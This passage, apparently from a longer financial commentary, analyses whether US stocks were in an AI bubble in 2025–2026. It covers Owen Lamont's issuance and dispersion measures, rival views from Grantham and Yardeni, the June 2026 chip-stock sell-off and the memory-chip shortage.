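If prices were too high, somebody should have been taking advantage of them. In *Bubble Watch, Part 4*, Lamont compares three ways that someone who knew in February 1999 that internet stocks were overpriced could have tried to profit. Betting against them would have been ruinous, because the Nasdaq then doubled. Options that paid out if prices were lower in August 2000 would have expired worthless. The founders of Pets.com, who started their company in February 1999, did better, because insiders were free to sell their shares by August 2000.

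In a note for Acadian Asset Management, Lamont counted only 90 US IPOs in 2025, compared with an average of 200 a year since 1980, 311 in 2021 and 677 in 1996. The companies that listed in 2025 were worth about $400 billion, which is a lot in dollars but only about 1% of the market. That share is ordinary, and well below the 3% in 2021 and 5% in 1999.

Lamont considered the usual explanations and found none convincing:

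- Regulation has made it expensive to be a public company.
- Start-ups can raise all they need in private markets.
- Bigger companies buy start-ups before they can list.
- New companies are already profitable and do not need cash.
- Only large, established companies can compete in AI.
- Index funds and similar products have displaced the active managers who used to buy new issues.

Lamont accepted that many of these explanations had some truth. But most explain why listings have declined over decades, and they did not prevent the wave of 2021. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, tightened accounting rules in 2002 and was as much of a burden in 2021 as in 2025. Lamont was also unimpressed by the claim that good companies do not need to go public, pointing out that bad ones have always been willing to. Nikola, for example, a maker of electric trucks that listed in 2020, advertised with a video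 of a truck that had no working engine and was rolling downhill.

Lamont concluded that either stocks were not overvalued, so owners had no special reason to sell, or the wave of share sales was still to come.

The comparison with 2021 answers complaints about regulation well, but it is weaker against the explanation specific to AI. The AI boom took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so events in 2021 cannot show whether small companies can compete in it. Companies also take time to set up and take public. In Lamont's joking schedule for a worthless AI company, the founders would set it up in December 2025 and take it public in December 2026. If a year is realistic, the quiet market of 2025 partly reflects what founders thought in 2024.

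Lamont described two ways the wave might arrive. OpenAI, Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX could all go public at $1 trillion each, or 300 companies could list at $10 billion each. Either would bring in $3 trillion of stock, enough to match 1999. He thought a listing by just one of the three would not count, because a single company may have its own reasons for going public, as Saudi Aramco did when it held the world's largest IPO in 2019.

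Even a real wave would not mean prices were about to fall. Netscape's IPO in August 1995 helped start the dot-com boom, and the market peaked more than four years later. The Japanese telephone company NTT listed in February 1987, almost three years before Japan's bubble burst.

### Enron and circular deals

Established companies were not selling stock either. In his note on Enron for Acadian Asset Management, Lamont extended his comparison of share counts to two more groups of five companies. The first was the most valuable Nasdaq companies in March 2000: Microsoft, Cisco, Intel, Oracle and Sun Microsystems. Four of them had increased their share counts and only Oracle had not, the reverse of the five largest US companies in 2025. The second was the technology companies of that era that later paid the most to settle lawsuits alleging accounting fraud: Enron, WorldCom, Nortel, AOL and Lucent.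 All five had issued stock between 1997 and 2000, and WorldCom's share count had more than doubled after a merger.

The contrast with 2025 is clear, but it is better evidence about the market than about fraud. Microsoft and Intel also issued stock in the 1990s, so a rising share count did not distinguish companies that cheated from those that did not.

Lamont also responded to people who called the AI boom a Ponzi scheme. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so it needs a constant supply of new money. Lamont thought the label did not fit because US listed companies were paying out more to shareholders than they raised from them. He acknowledged that companies might be funding their buybacks with unsustainable borrowing.

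The deals that AI companies were making with one another raised similar suspicions. In October 2025, for example, the chip designer AMD agreed to supply OpenAI and gave it warrants, which turn into AMD shares if certain conditions are met. In *Straight talk about circular deals in AI*, Lamont argued that the deal is not evidence either way about whether AMD is overpriced. He thought it would be a bad sign if OpenAI immediately sold the shares to the public, but if it kept them, no outsider would have put in any money. He compared the deal with the 1917 purchase of General Motors shares by DuPont, a General Motors supplier, which held them for 40 years and made a fortune.

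Lamont said he would worry if such deals led to sales of stock to outsiders, high or hidden borrowing, or misleading revenue and profit figures. As an example, he cited Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that committed $8 billion to financing its customers' purchases, which inflated its sales, and issued huge amounts of stock. He did not see these features in most of the AI deals.

Others did see some signs of a bubble. The second half of the investor Jeremy Grantham's essay *Valuing AI* (2026) is by Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial speculation, who pointed out that Meta kept the financing of a $30 billion data centre off its balance sheet. Meta had also lengthened the period over which it spreads the cost of its servers, from three years in 2020 to five and a half in 2025, which lowers the cost it reports each year and raises current profits. If the chips become obsolete sooner,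 both those profits and any estimate of the equity premium based on them are too high, and a count of shares would not reveal the error.

### Five signs of an AI bubble

At the end of the January article, Lamont listed what people might see in a full-blown AI bubble:

- The calendar is crowded with IPOs, at least one every business day, and many of them double on their first day of trading.
- SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all go public.
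- The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) issue $1 trillion in new equity to fund their massive capital spending.
- The Nasdaq 100 doubles in a year, as the Nasdaq did in 1999.
- CAPE rises to 80, similar to Japan's in 1989.

None of this had happened, though he thought much of it could in 2026. He wrote that if there was already a bubble, it was "a pretty weird" one, because companies planning to spend trillions were not using high share prices to raise the money.

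Some of the five signs are harder to meet than others. One IPO every business day is about 250 a year, fewer than in 2021, but a CAPE of 80 is almost twice the American record, so neither 1999–2000 nor 2021 would have met that condition. The list describes an extreme case, and Lamont's four tests could detect a bubble long before all five signs appeared.

The second and third signs would be enough to turn his main indicator from net buybacks to heavy net issuance. If the three giants listed at $1 trillion each and the Magnificent Seven sold another $1 trillion of stock, with prices unchanged and existing net buybacks of $500 billion continuing, companies would have sold a net $3.5 trillion of stock. That would equal about 5% of the enlarged market, as in 2000, even without a general rush to sell.

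### "Not a bubble yet"

On 1 February 2026 Fortune published an interview with Lamont. The S&P 500 had passed 7,000 for the first time as he spoke. He repeated that the smart money was not behaving as if there were a bubble, but added, "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet." He called the lack of IPOs "baffling" and joked that he was disappointed in America's white-collar criminals, who had been much more inventive in 2021.

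Much of the interview was about spending on AI, which Lamont called a "rational gamble" and compared with drilling for oil. If a well costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding oil worth $100 million, drilling is sensible even though four such wells in five lose money. Similarly, even if technology companies turn out to have built too many data centres, they may not have been foolish to build them. He added that spending booms, such as the railway boom, often come in the early or middle stages of a new technology.

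This defends the companies' managers better than it defends their share prices. Lamont himself told Fortune that periods of very heavy investment have historically been bad times to own stocks. He had sounded gloomier in early 2025, when, according to *Another Massive Misallocation Of Capital* (2025), he thought AI spending was very likely to lead to especially poor returns. In an undated podcast, Alpha Exchange's *Owen Lamont, Senior Vice President, Acadian Asset Management*, he tended to attribute excessive AI investment to over-optimism among companies and investors, which is hard to reconcile with a rational gamble.

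Chancellor offers a way to reconcile the two. He thinks the big technology companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can rationally invest for fear that a rival will win, even though together they invest too much.

Fortune also gave reasons to think the IPO drought would soon end. Blackstone's president said the private equity firm had one of the largest IPO pipelines in its history, and Kim Posnett of Goldman Sachs predicted an IPO "mega-cycle". The Wall Street Journal had just reported that OpenAI planned to go public in the fourth quarter of 2026. Lamont's strongest reason for saying there was no bubble might therefore disappear within the year.

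### Grantham's opposite verdict

Four days before the interview appeared, Grantham said that US stocks had been in a bubble for a long time. His firm, GMO, defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A standard deviation measures how far prices typically differ from the trend. If prices followed a bell curve, they would be at least two standard deviations above the trend only about 2% of the time.

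GMO has studied more than 300 such episodes. A few, such as the rise in oil prices after 1970, turned out to be lasting changes. But Grantham says that prices in large developed stock markets had always fallen back to the old trend before the most recent case, as they did in the US after 1929, 1972 and 2000. In the most recent case, however, the S&P 500 fell by 25% after its December 2021 peak, but then ChatGPT appeared and prices recovered before they had fallen to the trend. Grantham expects them to get there "sooner or later", but he gives no date, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong.

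Much of Grantham's dispute with Lamont is over the definition of a bubble. Grantham considers a high enough price a bubble, but Lamont also requires speculative trading by people who know that prices are too high, and he looks for companies selling shares into it. If soaring profits push prices far above trend, Grantham sees a bubble and Lamont may see a boom. That may be why Grantham lists 1972 as a bubble and Lamont doesn't.

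They agreed on many of the facts. Both thought US stocks were expensive and counted 1929, 2000 and 2021 as bubbles. Chancellor, who shares Grantham's verdict, conceded that the craze for AI start-ups had "not yet hit public equity markets", which is Lamont's main point. Grantham also wrote that the usual signs of a market top, such as a collapse in the most speculative stocks, had not yet appeared.

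But they would still disagree if they settled on one definition. Grantham does not accept high profits as a defence, because investors in 1929 and 2000 also paid record multiples of record earnings and assumed that the good times would last. The two sides also treat interest rates differently. Chancellor calls stocks extremely overpriced by every measure that has worked in the past, and cites CAPE and the market's value relative to the economy, neither of which takes bond yields into account. He expects most investors to suffer very large losses. Farran uses the excess CAPE yield, which does take them into account, to estimate that stocks will beat bonds by 2.9% a year over the next decade. Farran advises taking this estimate with a big grain of salt, but both forecasts can be checked against returns over the next ten years.

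### A bubble in private markets

Chancellor's best argument against Lamont is that AI companies were selling plenty of stock privately. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024 and $40 billion in 2025. Anthropic raised $750 million and then $16.5 billion. By Chancellor's figures, AI start-ups raised more than $200 billion in total in 2025, and he called private valuations the "frothiest of all". The private fundraising also weakens Lamont's reply that private markets had not prevented the IPO wave of 2021, because those markets could now supply far more money to a single company.

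Lamont accepted that there might be an AI bubble in private markets, and said that if so he would get out of them as soon as possible. But his question was about listed US stocks. He could also reply that the buyers of private shares are mostly professionals, while a bubble in his sense needs a crowd of newcomers. Adding the $200 billion to his figures would not reverse his result either, since companies would still have bought back about $300 billion more stock than they sold.

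Lamont counts an IPO at the company's full value, and counting OpenAI and Anthropic the same way changes the result. Chancellor reports valuations of $750 billion for OpenAI and $350 billion for Anthropic. If both had listed at those prices in 2025, they would have added $1.1 trillion to the market, and net issuance would have been about +0.9% instead of −0.9%. This would not have required owners to sell more shares than they did or investors to value the companies more highly.

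## March to early June 2026: record earnings forecasts and new doubts

US stocks fell in March 2026 after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and the price of oil jumped. By mid-March the S&P 500 was 4.4% below its January record, according to *S&P 500 will return just 3% a year for the next decade* (Tully, 2026). It reached its low for the year on 30 March. By early May it had climbed 16.1% to a new record, the market strategist Ed Yardeni noted in *Earnings-Led Meltup* (Yardeni QuickTakes).

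The war had not ended. Brent crude, which cost about $70 a barrel before the war, was still at $93 on 5 June because hardly any oil was getting through the Strait of Hormuz, CTV News reported. Investors were betting that a ceasefire would hold, and they were excited about AI. The large cloud companies led the first weeks of the rebound, Yardeni wrote in April. Shares in chip makers such as Micron and SK Hynix then rose steeply in May. By the end of that month the S&P 500 had risen for nine weeks in a row.

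### A market with few young companies

In early 2026 Lamont still had a statistical reason to like US stocks, which he gave in *America's geriatric stock market*. The piece is undated, but he gives Microsoft's age as 50.9 years. Microsoft was founded on 4 April 1975, so he must have written the piece between early February and mid-March.

Lamont measures the market's age by its new issue weight, the share of total market value in companies listed for less than three years. This share passed 14% in January 1930, 12% in February 2000 and 6% in October 2021. In November 2025 it was 1.3%, compared with a historical average of 4.6%. Before the current shortage of new listings, it had been lower only in 1934 and from 1976 to 1978, when stocks were very cheap.

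In a 2002 paper, Lamont used this weight to predict the market's return over the following month, with data from 1929 to 2001. High weights were followed by low returns. In early 2026 the same regression predicted high returns, and he wrote that the market, judged only by its age, was "a screaming buy". But he noted that valuation ratios did not make stocks look cheap, whereas they had in the late 1970s, and he thought the growth of private markets might have made the age measure unreliable.

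There are other reasons for caution. The correlation between the weight and the market's return over the next five years is −0.37, so the weight accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The weight is also slow to respond, and it peaked in January 1930, after the crash of October 1929, because a company counts as new for three years after it lists. It is not independent of net issuance either, since a shortage of IPOs lowers both. If SpaceX had listed at $1 trillion, the weight would have risen from 1.3% to about 2.8%, still below average.

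### Forecasts above the peak of 2000

On 3 June Lamont published a gloomier note, *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, about analysts' long-term earnings growth forecasts. These estimate how fast a company's operating profits will grow each year over the next three to five years. The figure for the S&P 500 is an average of these forecasts, weighted by company value. According to Yardeni, it reached 20.2% in the week of 5 May, above its dot-com bubble peak of 18.6%.

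Analysts have usually been too hopeful. Lamont calculated that since 1985 they had predicted average growth of 13% a year, while actual growth was about 7%. The difference becomes large over five years:

| Annual growth | Source of the figure | Profits after five years, starting from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2% | Analysts' forecast in May 2026 | $251 |
| 13% | Analysts' average forecast since 1985 | $184 |
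| 7% | Approximate actual growth since 1985 | $140 |

If investors pay for the first path and get the last, profits after five years will be 44% lower than they expected.

However, if analysts' forecasts are too high by the usual six points, profits will still grow by about 14% a year and nearly double in five years, which would be an excellent record. Anyone who expects 7% growth has to believe that analysts make larger errors when they are unusually optimistic.

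Weighting analysts' forecasts by market value may also exaggerate their usual error. Suppose two companies are each worth $100 billion. One earns $2 billion and analysts expect its profits to grow by 30%, while the other earns $8 billion and they expect 5%. The average forecast, weighted by market value, is 17.5%. But if both forecasts come true, the companies' combined profits will grow by only 10% in the first year. Lamont does not explain how he averaged actual growth, so some of the gap between 13% and 7% could come from the weighting.

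Lamont also left out a sentence of the Yardeni quotation, in which Yardeni wrote that long-term forecasts had risen even higher during the pandemic, so 20.2% was not a record. That earlier peak does not fit Lamont's claim that times of high predicted growth are typically bad times to invest. Anyone who bought the S&P 500 then was well ahead by June 2026, when the index set another record.

### How optimism could lead to low returns

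Lamont relied on *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, for evidence that high forecasts are a bad sign. For each month from December 1981 to December 2015, they compared the average long-term forecast for S&P 500 companies with earnings growth and stock returns over the following five years.

Their explanation begins with good news about profits. Analysts and investors respond by raising their expectations for the distant future, but they raise them too far, and share prices rise too far as well. Growth then falls short of the forecasts. As investors lower their expectations, prices lose the part of the rise that the news never justified, and returns are low. In simplified form, the model is:

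Forecast = rational forecast + distortion

Distortion = ρ × previous distortion + θ × news

Each distortion fades with time because ρ is below 1. People respond to news correctly if θ is zero and overreact if it is positive. With θ at 0.5, news that justifies raising a growth forecast by two points leads analysts to raise it by three. Prices can therefore disappoint investors later without any bad news, because the extra point fades.

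The data fit most of this account. Analysts tended to raise their long-term forecasts after years of strong earnings growth, and growth then tended to fall further short of those forecasts. Higher forecasts a year earlier were also linked to larger shortfalls, but too weakly for Bordalo and colleagues to rule out chance. So how much analysts had raised their forecasts was better evidence of coming disappointment than how high the forecasts had been to begin with.

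The forecast level alone accounted for 25% of the variation in stock returns over the next five years. When the researchers split it into last year's level and the change since then, that rose to 31%. Investors ended up with about 12% less money after five years when the change was one standard deviation higher, and about 16% less when the earlier level was one standard deviation higher.

Forecasts for the coming year, by contrast, accounted for only 3% of the variation in five-year returns. Lamont groups high recent profits, next-year forecasts and long-term forecasts as the "good news" of 2026, but in this research only the long-term forecasts are a useful warning.

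Bordalo and colleagues tested the objection that analysts may work backwards from share prices, entering whatever growth rate justifies an expensive stock's price. High long-term forecasts would then predict low returns only because high prices do. When the researchers added the ratio of prices to dividends to their calculation, the forecasts still had predictive power. Analysts also still raised their forecasts after strong earnings when the researchers took past stock returns into account.

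But the forecasts added little predictive power beyond prices. The price-dividend ratio alone accounted for 48% of the variation in five-year returns, and adding the forecasts raised this to 52%. Bordalo and colleagues expected a small gain, since in their theory high prices and high forecasts come from the same mistaken beliefs. For anyone using Lamont's tests, an expensive market and very hopeful analysts are therefore closer to one warning than two.

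The sample is also smaller than it looks, because its more than 400 months contain only about eight five-year periods that don't overlap. One of those includes the dot-com crash. The researchers therefore repeated the test on individual companies and left out 1998–2002 and 2007–2009. Companies whose forecasts had been too optimistic still had lower returns, so the result does not depend entirely on the crashes in those years.

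The researchers also found that the tenth of stocks with the lowest growth forecasts beat the tenth with the highest by an average of 5.5% a year. They estimate that this gap widens to 23.5% a year when the average forecast for the whole market rises from its usual 12.2% to 15.5%. This is relevant to AI stocks because they suggest that overreaction is strongest in whichever sector is "hot" at the time.

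These equations can't reliably turn 20.2% into a forecast for 2031. An average of 15.5% is two standard deviations above normal. If Yardeni's series is comparable, 20.2% is almost five above, well outside the data from which the researchers estimated their effects.

### The case for higher prices

Yardeni looked at the same forecasts and became more optimistic. On 10 May he raised his year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,700 to 8,250. This was the highest target among leading Wall Street forecasters, according to *Market guru Yardeni sees S&P 500 hitting 8,250 this year* (Ma, 2026). He now expected the companies in the index to earn $330 a share in 2026 and $375 in 2027, up from $310 and $350, but he was still more cautious than the average analyst. His main assumption was that the economy would stay resilient, as it had through the pandemic, the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises and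 the trade war.

In *US MARKET CALL*, published by Yardeni QuickTakes around the end of May, Yardeni contrasted the 1990s, when investors bought for fear of missing out, with the 2026 rally, which he attributed to "fabulous earnings momentum". He thought a rise led by profits should last longer than one in which investors pay more for each dollar of profit. Later in June he supported this with the S&P 500's forward price/earnings ratio, which was 20.4, compared with 25.0 in early 2000. The gap was much larger for technology companies, at 23.0 compared with 55.0.

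That is a real difference from the dot-com bubble, but in January CAPE had been close to its dot-com peak. The two ratios differed because analysts expected profits over the coming year to be almost twice their ten-year average. Stocks were reasonably priced only if those profits lasted and grew, and otherwise very expensive.

This is even clearer in Yardeni's other measure, the forward price/earnings ratio divided by the long-term growth forecast. It came to 1.03, which he said made the market look cheap. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for early 2000. But Lamont distrusts the growth forecast, which was 20.2%. Replacing it with the 13% that analysts have usually predicted raises the ratio to 1.6, and using the 7% that companies have delivered raises it to 3. Yardeni himself wrote that the market looked cheap "unless earnings growth expectations" collapsed, as they did after 2000.

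Yardeni had more doubts later in June, when the long-term forecast reached 23.1% for the S&P 500 and 38.0% for its technology companies. In another *US MARKET CALL* from Yardeni QuickTakes, he pointed out that gains on investments in AI companies had made up 58% of Alphabet's net profit in the first quarter and 52% of Amazon's. Such gains depend on AI companies' valuations, so they could disappear in a downturn. He remained optimistic, partly because earnings growth was also speeding up at the 493 companies outside the Magnificent Seven.

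Recent history also supports him. Rob Arnott, the founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates, told Tully that earnings per share had grown by more than 11% a year since 2016, much closer to what analysts usually predict. But Arnott expected growth to return to 5.3% a year, because profits cannot outgrow the economy forever. Adding dividends of about 1.2% and subtracting 3.4 percentage points a year for falling price/earnings ratios, he forecast that the S&P 500 would return 3.1% a year over the next decade. More than half of the drop from the previous decade's 15.5% comes from lower growth and shrinking ratios, whose timing is a guess.

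Lamont offered his own misjudgment of Tesla as a counterexample. In 2016, when he was teaching at Harvard, he thought the company was absurdly overvalued, and his lecture notes called investors' hopes for it stupid. Over the next five years Tesla's business grew enough to make the 2016 price look justified, and Lamont wrote "Mea culpa". Tesla shows that very high expectations can come true, but a single company can meet them by taking customers from others. The S&P 500 companies as a group would need much of their extra profit to come from outside the index, from faster economic growth, or from a larger share of income going to profits instead of wages.

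He was also unsure whether forecasts were driving prices or following them. South Korean share prices had tripled in a year, yet the forward price/earnings ratio had fallen, so analysts' profit forecasts must have more than tripled. Analysts may have raised their forecasts because of good news about Korean technology companies, and investors may then have responded. Or prices may have risen first, and analysts may have hurried to raise their forecasts to match. The falling ratio is much less reassuring if prices rose first. Bordalo and colleagues found that American analysts had not merely copied prices, but their evidence does not cover Korea in 2026.

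The most practical weakness is that relatively few analysts have made long-term forecasts in recent years, as Lamont says in an endnote to his article. Technology and communications companies made up 47% of the value of the S&P 500 in June 2026, so a handful of analysts who follow the largest companies could change the average a lot. The 20.2% may therefore be a poorer guide to what investors in general believed than the 18.6% of 2000.

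### The fall of 5 June

Technology stocks fell sharply on Friday 5 June, two days after Lamont's note. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 4.18%, its largest daily loss since April 2025. The S&P 500 fell 2.64%. Chip makers lost more than $1 trillion in value, and an index of their shares had its biggest daily fall since March 2020, according to Reuters' *Wall Street tumbles as strong jobs data sparks rate fears* (2026).

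The trouble had started on Wednesday evening, when the chip designer Broadcom gave a disappointing forecast. Ma (2026) reported in *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* that this set off selling on Thursday. On Friday the government announced that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, about twice what economists expected. Investors concluded that the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise interest rates, and bond yields rose.

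Broadcom's forecast was the kind of disappointment Lamont had in mind, but the jobs report was good news about the economy. It hurt stocks because higher interest rates make bonds more attractive. Higher rates also weaken one of the reasons Lamont gave in January for doubting that stocks were clearly overvalued.

The losses were concentrated in chip stocks. Micron fell 13.3%, Broadcom 7.9% and Nvidia 6.2%, while roughly as many S&P 500 stocks rose as fell, CTV News reported. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo blamed investors' crowded bets on chip makers, not any change in the companies' prospects. He did not think the rise in chip stocks was over, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026). Even after the fall, the S&P 500 was up 7.9% for the year.

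On 8 June, a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026), *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999*, connected the sell-off with Lamont's note. The headline comes from the note's closing sentence. Lichtenberg reported the growth figures correctly but also wrote that Lamont considered rising earnings expectations the clearest sign of a bubble. Lamont did not make that claim in the note or say that there was a bubble, and growth forecasts are not among his four tests.

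Lichtenberg found others who were uneasy. The investor Ray Dalio said his bubble indicators were near, but not yet at, their 1929 and 2000 levels. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, saw "a lot of exuberance" and compared the mood with 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007. He also argued that government deficits of $10 trillion to $12 trillion over six or seven years had raised companies' profits. If he is right, analysts who extrapolate recent growth are partly assuming that governments will keep borrowing on that scale.

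A similar question arises over AI spending. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management cited estimates that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 78% in 2026, to $739 billion. Chip makers count their sales to these companies as revenue at once, while the buyers spread the cost over several years, so a spending boom lifts the combined profits of the S&P 500 before anyone knows whether the spending will be profitable. In 2024, James Covello of Goldman Sachs estimated that the returns should be visible within two years. On 2 June 2026, he said that companies had moved further from making money on AI.

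Lichtenberg also cited optimistic forecasts. Deutsche Bank expected the S&P 500 to end the year at 8,000, and Goldman Sachs expected it to reach 8,300 within twelve months. He added that one bad day did not prove the critics right. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned of "irrational exuberance" more than three years before the market peaked in 2000.

The article's news about share sales mattered most for Lamont's tests. Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast for the money raised in US IPOs in 2026 from $160 billion to $225 billion. It expected all sales of new stock, including convertible bonds, to reach $675 billion, or about 1% of the market's value, before subtracting buybacks. Meta's shares had fallen 5.5% on 5 June after a report that it might sell stock to pay for AI infrastructure. Anthropic had filed confidentially for an IPO, and SpaceX had filed publicly.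 Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value, so SpaceX alone could outweigh a year of net buybacks if it listed at the $1 trillion he had imagined in January.

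## June 2026: the "season of chaos" note and its evidence

Lamont's next note was about the gaps between the returns of individual stocks, which had become almost as wide as at the height of the dot-com bubble. He published *The whirlwind is upon us* for Acadian Asset Management in the second week of June, a few days after chip stocks fell, and Lichtenberg reported on it on Friday 12 June. Lamont wrote that the world stock market was "now as wild as it was during the tech-stock bubble" and blamed excitement about AI. His monthly figures end in May, so they do not include the losses of 5 June.

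### How to measure return dispersion

To measure how widely stocks' returns are spread around the return of their index, Lamont uses this formula, in which Σ means "add up for all stocks":

Dispersion = √ Σ [weight × (stock's return − index return)²]

The formula uses companies' weights at the end of the previous month. It squares the gaps, so a gap of 80 points counts sixteen times as much as one of 20, and a stock that trails the index counts as much as one that beats it by the same margin.

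Suppose an index contains two companies of equal size. If one gains 10% and the other loses 10%, the index is flat and dispersion is 10%. If both gain 10%, the index rises by 10% and dispersion is zero. In practice, however, dispersion and market volatility tend to rise together.

Lamont calculated dispersion for the MSCI All Country World Index (ACWI), which covers stocks around the world, in each of the 377 months from January 1995 to May 2026. The average reading was 7.6%. These were the five highest:

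| Month | Dispersion | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 18.2% | 2.4 times as high |
| February 2000 | 15.9% | 2.1 times as high |
| May 2026 | 15.6% | 2.1 times as high |
| April 2026 | 15.0% | 2.0 times as high |
| April 2009 | 14.8% | 1.9 times as high |

The two months that ranked above May 2026 both fell within the last four months of the dot-com boom. But April 2009, which ranked fifth, was not a bubble. Share prices were recovering from the financial crisis, and according to Lamont's earlier chart, the best time to buy stocks since 1990 had just passed. Lamont acknowledges that dispersion also rises when markets are under stress.

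Like April 2009, April 2026 followed a market low, this time on 30 March, so part of its dispersion may have come from the rebound. The rebound explains May's dispersion less well, because US stocks were setting records by then. The S&P 500 had 11 all-time closing highs that month, as Ganti noted in *Cashing in the Chips?* (2026).

The figures describe the world market, while Lamont's four tests are about US stocks. This matters because one of the two companies he singled out is South Korean.

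### Micron and SK Hynix in May

ACWI returned 5.2% in May. The table shows the five stocks that contributed most to that return. The last column is not in Lamont's note but follows from his formula and rounded figures.

| Stock | Weight at start of May | Return in May | Contribution to index return | Share of squared dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4.0% | 15.1% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| Micron | 0.6% | 87.8% | 0.5 points | 17% |
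| SK Hynix | 0.5% | 78.6% | 0.4 points | 11% |
| Microsoft | 2.9% | 10.7% | 0.3 points | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.3 points | Less than 0.1% |

Micron and SK Hynix made up only 1.1% of the index but supplied about 0.9 points of its return, or 17% of the total. Their share of the dispersion was larger still:

- Micron: 0.006 × (0.878 − 0.052)² = 0.0041
- SK Hynix: 0.005 × (0.786 − 0.052)² = 0.0027
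- Whole index: 0.156² = 0.0243

The two stocks account for 0.0068 of the 0.0243, or 28%. Since the weights are rounded to one decimal place, the true share could be from about 25% to 30%.

The other 72% came from the rest of the market. The chip makers Micron and SK Hynix were the most striking examples of May's dispersion, but if they had only matched the other stocks, dispersion would still have been about 13%, far above the average of 7.6%.

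To find precedents, Lamont looked at more than 800,000 monthly returns of individual stocks since 1995 and ranked those of companies with an index weight of 1% or less by how much they moved the index. Micron's return in May 2026 ranked first and SK Hynix's in the same month ranked fourth, with Tesla (October 2021) and Broadcom (December 2024) between them. EMC, a data storage company, ranked fifth for its 46.4% loss in February 2001. SK Hynix's contribution was about the same as Broadcom's, so the two moves in May 2026 stand out more for happening in the same month than for the size of either.

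### Why a top-heavy market is not enough

Lamont argues that the dominance of a few giant companies in stock indices does not by itself explain the high dispersion. He points out that the market had been just as concentrated in recent years while dispersion was modest.

He is right because, in the formula, a large weight adds to dispersion only if the stock's return is far from the index return. Nvidia was the largest company in the index, but it added almost nothing to dispersion because its 5.8% return was so close to the index's 5.2%. A very large company also pulls the index return towards its own. At the extreme, an index with only one company always has zero dispersion.

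Concentration does, however, make dispersion more sensitive to the largest stocks. If Nvidia had gained 30% in May, it would have added about as much to squared dispersion as SK Hynix did by gaining 78.6%. May was unusual because the largest stocks behaved fairly normally while companies a fraction of their size moved the whole market.

Small companies often rise by 50% in a month without noticeably moving the index. Micron and SK Hynix were large enough to move it, yet they rose as sharply as small speculative stocks.

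### The shortage of memory chips

Both companies make memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge quantities. The main type is DRAM, the fast memory that holds the data a processor is working on. AI processors use a special form called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking layers of DRAM to improve performance and save power (Otto, *Micron*, 2026).

Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung control more than 90% of the world's supply of DRAM, according to the Miami Herald's *Micron stock sends a strong signal amid chip shortage*. When demand from AI companies surged, all three shifted factories from memory for phones and laptops to the more profitable AI chips. Advisor Perspectives' *Mag 7, Memory and Semiconductors* (2026) reports that memory prices then rose by 80% to 90% in a single quarter, and that data centres came to use an estimated 70% of the world's output, up from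 about a quarter a few years earlier.

A price rise of that size raises profits by a much larger percentage. Suppose a chip costs $60 to make and sells for $100. If the price rises by 85% and the cost stays the same, the profit on each chip more than triples, from $40 to $125. Samsung reported a 48-fold jump in its chip business's quarterly profits, according to The Edge Singapore. So a very large rise in these share prices was not absurd in itself.

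The shortage also hurt other companies. The Edge Singapore cited an analyst who saw a high risk for smartphone and game console makers, which buy the same chips. By then, memory stocks had gained about 120% for the year, while consumer electronics stocks had gained about 3%. A single shortage can therefore increase dispersion by raising some companies' profits and other companies' costs.

But not all of the rise in May followed news about profits. On 26 May Micron's shares jumped more than 19% after the bank UBS raised its price target from $535 to $1,525, SiliconANGLE reported in *Micron and SK Hynix surpass $1T valuation milestone* (2026). With compounding, that one day accounts for more than a quarter of Micron's gain for the month. UBS pointed to long-term contracts with partly fixed prices, and expected investors to start valuing Micron at a more "normal" multiple of its profits. The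 contracts are a real change in the business, but a higher multiple means only that investors will pay more for the same profits, and they may later decide to pay less.

How much the companies are worth depends largely on how long the shortage lasts. In an outlook report that Fortune (2026) quoted in July, Harbor predicted that meaningful new supply would arrive no earlier than 2028. High prices give all three manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which could bring prices back down. In the example above, a fall in the price from $185 back to $100 would cut the profit by 68%.

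### One boom or many separate stories

Micron and SK Hynix rose for much the same reason, and so did many other stocks. Lamont points out that the winners of April and May were American, Korean and Taiwanese technology companies with high beta and high momentum. A stock has a high beta if it tends to move more than the market, and high momentum if it has recently done well. Investors call such shared characteristics factors. When a factor moves sharply, the stocks that share it move too, and dispersion rises even if no company has news of its own.

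American data fit this explanation. In May the S&P 500's technology stocks gained 19.8% and its energy stocks lost 5.6%, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dashboard* (2026). Without technology, the index would have lost 0.5%. Differences between sectors also accounted for more of the index's dispersion than usual.

A single sector can create a lot of dispersion. Technology was about 40% of the index. If 40% of an index gains 19.8% and the other 60% loses 0.5%, dispersion is about 10%, even if all the stocks within each group have the same return.

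Momentum was just as extreme. Edwards (2026), also of S&P Dow Jones Indices, reported that an index of S&P 500 stocks with strong momentum gained 44.4% in the second quarter, its best quarter on record. The index gained only 7.5% in June, so most of the rise came in April and May, the two months Lamont was writing about.

The rise of the market as a whole explains little, however. Petajisto (2013), in *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance*, splits dispersion into two parts:

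Dispersion² = (spread of betas × market return)² + (spread of stock-specific returns)²

The first part is large when the market moves a lot in either direction, because high-beta stocks then move much more than low-beta ones. But May's market return of 5.2% was too small to make it large. Even if the betas had a standard deviation of 1, which would be very wide, the first part would have made up only 11% of May's squared dispersion.

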